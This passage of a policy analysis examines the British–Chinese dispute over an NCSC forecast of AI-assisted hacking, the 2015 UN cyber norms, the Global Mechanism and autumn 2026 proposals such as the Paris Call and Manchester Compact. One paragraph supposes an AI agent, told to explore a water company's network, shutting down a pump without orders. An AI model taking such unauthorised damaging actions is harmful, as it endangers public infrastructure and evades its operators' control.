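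According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The first group is headed "Build the American Alternative", which makes the commercial aim explicit. However, the recommendations are not law, and Mao cannot have been responding to the report because it appeared 16 days after her answer.

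Britain did not sign the distillation advisory, although the NCSC often publishes jointly with the American agencies. This is only mild evidence that the two countries' policies differ, because the alleged victims were all American and the NSA may not have asked Britain to join.

### The case for Mao's reading

Britain's treatment of Huawei is the best precedent for China's suspicion. In January 2020 Britain decided, with the NCSC's advice, that it could manage the risk of letting Huawei supply part of its 5G mobile network. The United States objected strongly and then restricted Huawei's access to chips. The NCSC reassessed the risk, and in July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered its removal by 2027. The NCSC had a genuine technical reason, because Huawei would have to replace familiar chips with ones that were harder to check.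 But American restrictions had created the problem, and a Chinese company lost a large market after a British security assessment.

A Chinese official who remembers this could reasonably expect the same to happen with AI. The United States wants to limit Chinese models, and the House chairs' recommendations include working with allies. A British forecast that ranks China first among hostile states would be useful to ministers who later wanted to limit them too. The NCSC asked only for better security in November 2026, but on this view that hardly matters, because the assessment has to come before any ban.

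The argument makes future restrictions plausible. It explains less well why the NCSC wrote the forecast, because the same argument could be made against almost any British warning about China, including an accurate one.

### The case against it

The NCSC's advice would be an odd way to suppress Chinese AI, because better security at British organisations does not take customers away from Chinese developers. If the agency had the motive Mao described, it would more likely have warned companies against using Chinese models, especially as independent tests had already found their safeguards weak.

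Britain would also gain little. It has no leading model to protect, apart from Google's work in London, so American companies would collect most of the profits if Chinese models disappeared from the British market. British companies would lose a cheap option. Pleasing the United States is a possible reason to accept that loss, as it was with Huawei, but a less direct motive than the one Mao suggested.

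The British government had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with China. It wanted more trade, had approved China's plans for a very large new embassy in London, and had set up a Cyber Dialogue in which officials from both countries could discuss hacking in private. When it announced the December 2025 sanctions in *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025), it took care to mention that China had delivered almost a third of global economic growth over the past decade, and said that challenging threats allowed it to "pursue cooperation where it is in our interest". As of November 2025, it had not decided whether to put China with Russia and Iran in the stricter tier of its register of foreign influence.

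Critics in Britain often accuse the government of playing down the threat from China. In September 2025 prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China because they decided the evidence did not show that China was a threat to national security. The Conservatives, who had a political interest in the claim, said the government had let the case collapse to protect economic relations. The government denied it. If trade does distort what Britain says about China, it would tend to make the warnings milder.

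These reasons for restraint apply to ministers more than to the NCSC, whose analysts do not negotiate trade deals. The NCSC could therefore be too alarmed even if the government is too accommodating. But Mao accused Britain as a whole, and a government that wanted to suppress Chinese AI would presumably not have left it on sale to everyone outside its own offices.

That could change in 2027, when the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the ones that solved its hardest hacking test. Chinese companies will probably release some of them, and ministers would then have a real security reason to restrict Chinese models, as well as American encouragement. A restriction would hold back Chinese AI whatever the reason, so the fairest test of motive would be whether Britain imposed the same limits on an American open-weight model that was equally good at hacking.

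## Where rules for AI-assisted hacking should be made

Mao's one constructive proposal was that states should use the United Nations to write new rules on AI-related cyber risks. China and Britain both accepted a set of UN norms on state hacking in 2015, and the UN now has a permanent forum for discussing them. The two governments disagree about whether those norms and existing international law are enough, and about who should decide that a state has broken them.

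### The norms of 2015

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. That December the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, called on all members to follow them. The norms are voluntary political commitments, so a government that ignores one does not breach a treaty.

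Six of the norms matter most for this dispute:

| What states should do | Bearing on AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|
| Not intentionally damage or disrupt critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Covers an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but probably not spying |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | Matches the NCSC's advice to British organisations |
| Respond when another state asks for help against an attack on its infrastructure | Britain could ask China to stop an attack coming from Chinese servers |
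| Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts | Covers private hackers only if the government knows about them |
| Try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools | Unclear for ARTEX, which security testers can also use |
| Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | Hard to reconcile with keeping flaws secret for spying, as several governments do |

Under the other five, states should cooperate on cyber security, weigh all the relevant information after an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, and not harm each other's emergency response teams.

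None of the norms mentions AI, but they can still apply to AI-assisted hacking because they mostly cover what hackers do rather than the tools they use. A state that blacks out a foreign city breaks the norm on infrastructure whether a person or an AI agent found the way in.

However, AI does expose a weakness in the wording of the norm on infrastructure, which applies to intentional damage. Suppose a hacker tells an AI agent to explore a water company's network, and the agent shuts down a pump by mistake. The hacker's government could truthfully say that nobody intended the damage. New rules could improve on this by settling whether a state is responsible for what its AI agents do without orders.

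The norms also have an older gap, unrelated to AI. Hackers who quietly keep access to a power company have not damaged anything yet, so the norm does not clearly forbid what American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing. States have never agreed to ban ordinary spying either, which was the apparent aim of most publicly reported AI-assisted intrusions by Chinese groups. The norms therefore cover the attacks people fear most, but little of what those groups have done with AI so far.

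### The permanent UN forum

UN talks on cyber security used to take place in temporary bodies. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two working groups open to every member state. The last working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years. Its main achievement, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, was an agreement to set up a permanent body.

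The new body, usually called the Global Mechanism, meets in full once a year and covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. A conference will review its work every five years.

Delegates from countries including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier for hackers at the first full meeting, in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to the summary in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, by UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. The NCSC used the same phrase in its annual review. Others outside Britain therefore share its general view of the technology, whether or not its claims about China are correct.

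The meeting's chair also confirmed that Australia and Egypt would lead a smaller group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, including threats from new technology. The first meetings of such groups are scheduled for 7 to 11 December (Global Partners Digital, 2026). This group would be a very suitable place for China to propose a rule on AI-assisted hacking.

The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so any determined state can block an agreement. China's Security Council veto does not apply there, but China can still block agreements, as can Britain, Russia and the United States. Global Partners Digital warned that the body could become another arena for geopolitical stalemate.

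Two sets of UN talks, the Global Mechanism and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, could also both neglect AI-assisted hacking, because diplomats in each could fairly easily decide that it was a matter for the other. The Global Dialogue covers AI in general. In July, some delegates wanted the Global Mechanism to avoid repeating work on AI done by other UN bodies, including the Global Dialogue.

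### China's case for new rules

In July, before Mao spoke, China's delegation gave the Global Mechanism a position paper on cyber governance that added "digital sovereignty" to China's older principle of cyber sovereignty, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese officials use "cyber sovereignty" to mean that each state has the right to govern the internet on its own territory without outside interference.

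The best argument for the UN is that every state can take part. Ghana, for example, faces the same kinds of attack as Britain but has no say in what the Five Eyes partners decide. Rules that many governments helped to write would also be harder for any of them to dismiss as a Western or Chinese project.

China can also argue that existing law is less settled than Britain implies. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states, less than a fifth of the UN's 193 members, have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. More governments have a view on record through the common positions of the African Union and the European Union, but many of the published positions are quite general.

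Mao asked only for "new international rules", which could mean a treaty or another list of voluntary norms. Russia wants to go further. Its delegation pressed for legally binding agreements in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association.

States showed in December 2024 that they can agree on a binding cyber treaty at the UN. The UN convention against cybercrime obliges its members to outlaw hacking by criminals and to help each other's police. Agreement took five years from the General Assembly's decision to start work, even though the convention does not regulate members' own intelligence services, a much more sensitive subject. A similar effort that began now would finish in about 2031, three years after the date in the NCSC's forecast.

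Britain and its allies also have reason to be cautious because a broad principle of digital sovereignty could help governments justify censorship. A state that may govern its own internet as it likes may also decide what its citizens can read online. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting new rules to attacks on computer systems, but Chinese and Russian diplomats have often treated harmful information as part of the same problem.

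### The British case for existing law

Britain holds that international law already applies to what states do online. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and customary law forbids coercive interference in another state's affairs, whether by military or cyber means. China has accepted that the Charter applies, including in the 2015 report. In Britain's view, some states ignore the law, and negotiating new rules would give them an excuse to delay complying until the negotiations ended.

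Many other governments seem to share some of this view. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes a strong consensus for carrying out existing agreements before making new ones. Russia's demands in July show that not every government agreed. Still, most delegates who spoke at the body's opening session had not put first what Mao was asking for.

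Enforcing the law has mostly meant allied governments jointly naming the culprit and sometimes imposing sanctions. Chinese officials object that the accusers are also the judges. The 2015 report partly supports this complaint, because the experts wrote that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. British governments have held since 2018 that no law obliges them to publish the evidence behind an attribution. The two positions are compatible, but together they give an accused state a right to an explanation without requiring anyone to provide it publicly.

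The two countries also disagree about sovereignty. China treats respect for sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace, so breaking into a computer in another country can be illegal even if nothing stops working. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that he could not find a specific rule of this kind beyond the ban on coercive intervention. Much Chinese espionage would therefore be unlawful on China's view but lawful on Britain's, which would make British complaints about it political rather than legal. China's rule would restrict hackers on both sides more than Britain's would, so Beijing probably values it more for control of the internet at home.

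### Who would check

The usual objection to new rules is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors cannot count copies of an AI model as they can missiles, or see what a government does with them. People can also use the same framework to test a company's defences or to attack them. A ban on using AI for hacking would therefore be almost impossible to police.

A rule against attacking certain targets, such as hospitals and water supplies, would be easier to check because the damage would usually be visible, but investigators would still have to establish who was responsible. In late November somebody attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).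 His office named no culprit in its statement of 30 November, and investigators were still at work. A UN body would have had less access to the evidence, so it would probably not have identified the attacker any sooner.

This objection applies to the British approach too. No inspectors check whether states obey existing law or the 2015 norms, and Britain relies on judgements by intelligence agencies that China does not trust. An independent body that examined evidence from both sides would answer part of the Chinese complaint, though Mao did not suggest one. Researchers at RAND proposed an international body of this kind in 2017, but governments would have to show it material they prefer to keep secret.

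### The proposals of autumn 2026

Politicians and officials made several proposals about AI in the weeks around the dispute. None of them would directly restrict hacking by states:

| Proposal | Who has joined | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin's call, September | No other government named | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states, including Britain, and nine companies | Shared testing methods, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms |
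| San Francisco Declaration, mid-November | Ten states, including Britain and the United States | Cooperation to protect sensitive AI technology |
| António Guterres's call, 23 November | Open to all UN members, no signatories | None yet |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Planned for the G20, no signatories | None yet |

*'New arena for strategic rivalry'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for regulations and guardrails on AI to prevent a new arms race. Western governments blame his ministry for much of China's hacking, so they have reason to be sceptical. But as head of a spy agency, he knows better than most people what AI tools can do, and he has his own country's networks to worry about. His call makes Mao's proposal look less like an improvised reply to Britain.

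President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, not including Britain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists more states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits one company from the Canadian list, Japan's Sakana AI.

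The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, especially for misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents. Developers promised to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, and acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models. These measures could make AI-assisted hacking harder for criminals, but a signatory government could keep its promises and still use AI in its own hacking.

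A more basic problem is that China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds that there are no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. No Chinese developer signed either, so the clause on open-weight models does not apply to the companies that make the strongest ones.

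The San Francisco Declaration gives China better grounds for suspicion than the NCSC's advice on updates and backups does. It aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Britain signed alongside the United States, Japan, India and six others, within two weeks of Mao's accusation that Britain wanted to hold back Chinese AI. Protecting technology from theft is legitimate, but China is the country American officials most want to keep it from.

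UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that AI could amplify dangers in cyberspace (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

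Guterres's proposal favours a forum close to the one Mao chose, but it is mostly about the safety of AI systems. Mao did not mention independent oversight, which could be uncomfortable for both China and the West. A secretary-general cannot bind member states, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The British plan would include China. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the United States, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. In September, he presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

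The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". Only the last aim might cover hacking, and governments would presumably disagree about whether a state's own hackers count as bad actors.

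Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Other governments may ask why they should accept standards that Britain has not yet made binding on its own companies.

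Mao's warning about British credibility matters in practice because the G20 also works by consensus and Burnham cannot get his compact without China. His office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and would speak to OpenAI's, but it mentioned no Chinese developer. Britain would lose little by speaking to one early, and doing so would make its claim to be an honest broker more convincing.

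The G20 is a compromise between a small group of states and the UN. It includes the states with the strongest AI models, so a G20 agreement could matter more than one among the signatories in Paris. It leaves out Iran and North Korea, both of which the NCSC has accused of hacking, and most developing countries are represented only indirectly, through the African Union, if at all. The United States may be as hard to persuade as China. In September President Donald Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

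G20 leaders agreed on a rule about state hacking in November 2015, declaring that no country should use it to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They set up no way to check compliance. Three years later Britain accused a Chinese group, APT10, of breaking the promise, and China denied it.

### The Cyber Dialogue between Britain and China

The two governments also have a private channel for disputes like this one. Bloomberg Law's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported in January that security officials had established a Cyber Dialogue after a series of hacking accusations. Its sources, who were anonymous because the agreement was not public, said the dialogue would improve communication, let officials discuss deterrence in private and help prevent escalation.

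The dates and results of the confidential channel's meetings do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether officials used it to discuss the NCSC's forecast. Mao did not mention the channel in her answer, but that is little evidence either way, since officials who had used it would have good reason not to announce it.

The dialogue cannot replace international rules, because two governments cannot bind others and outsiders cannot see what the two promise each other. But it is better suited than public statements to discussing evidence. British officials could show their Chinese counterparts some of the evidence behind an accusation without publishing it, and Chinese officials could answer without appearing to concede anything. The two sides could sensibly start with the technical reply on APT31 that China says Britain ignored, and the information China says it gave Britain about the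 attack on the Chinese time centre.
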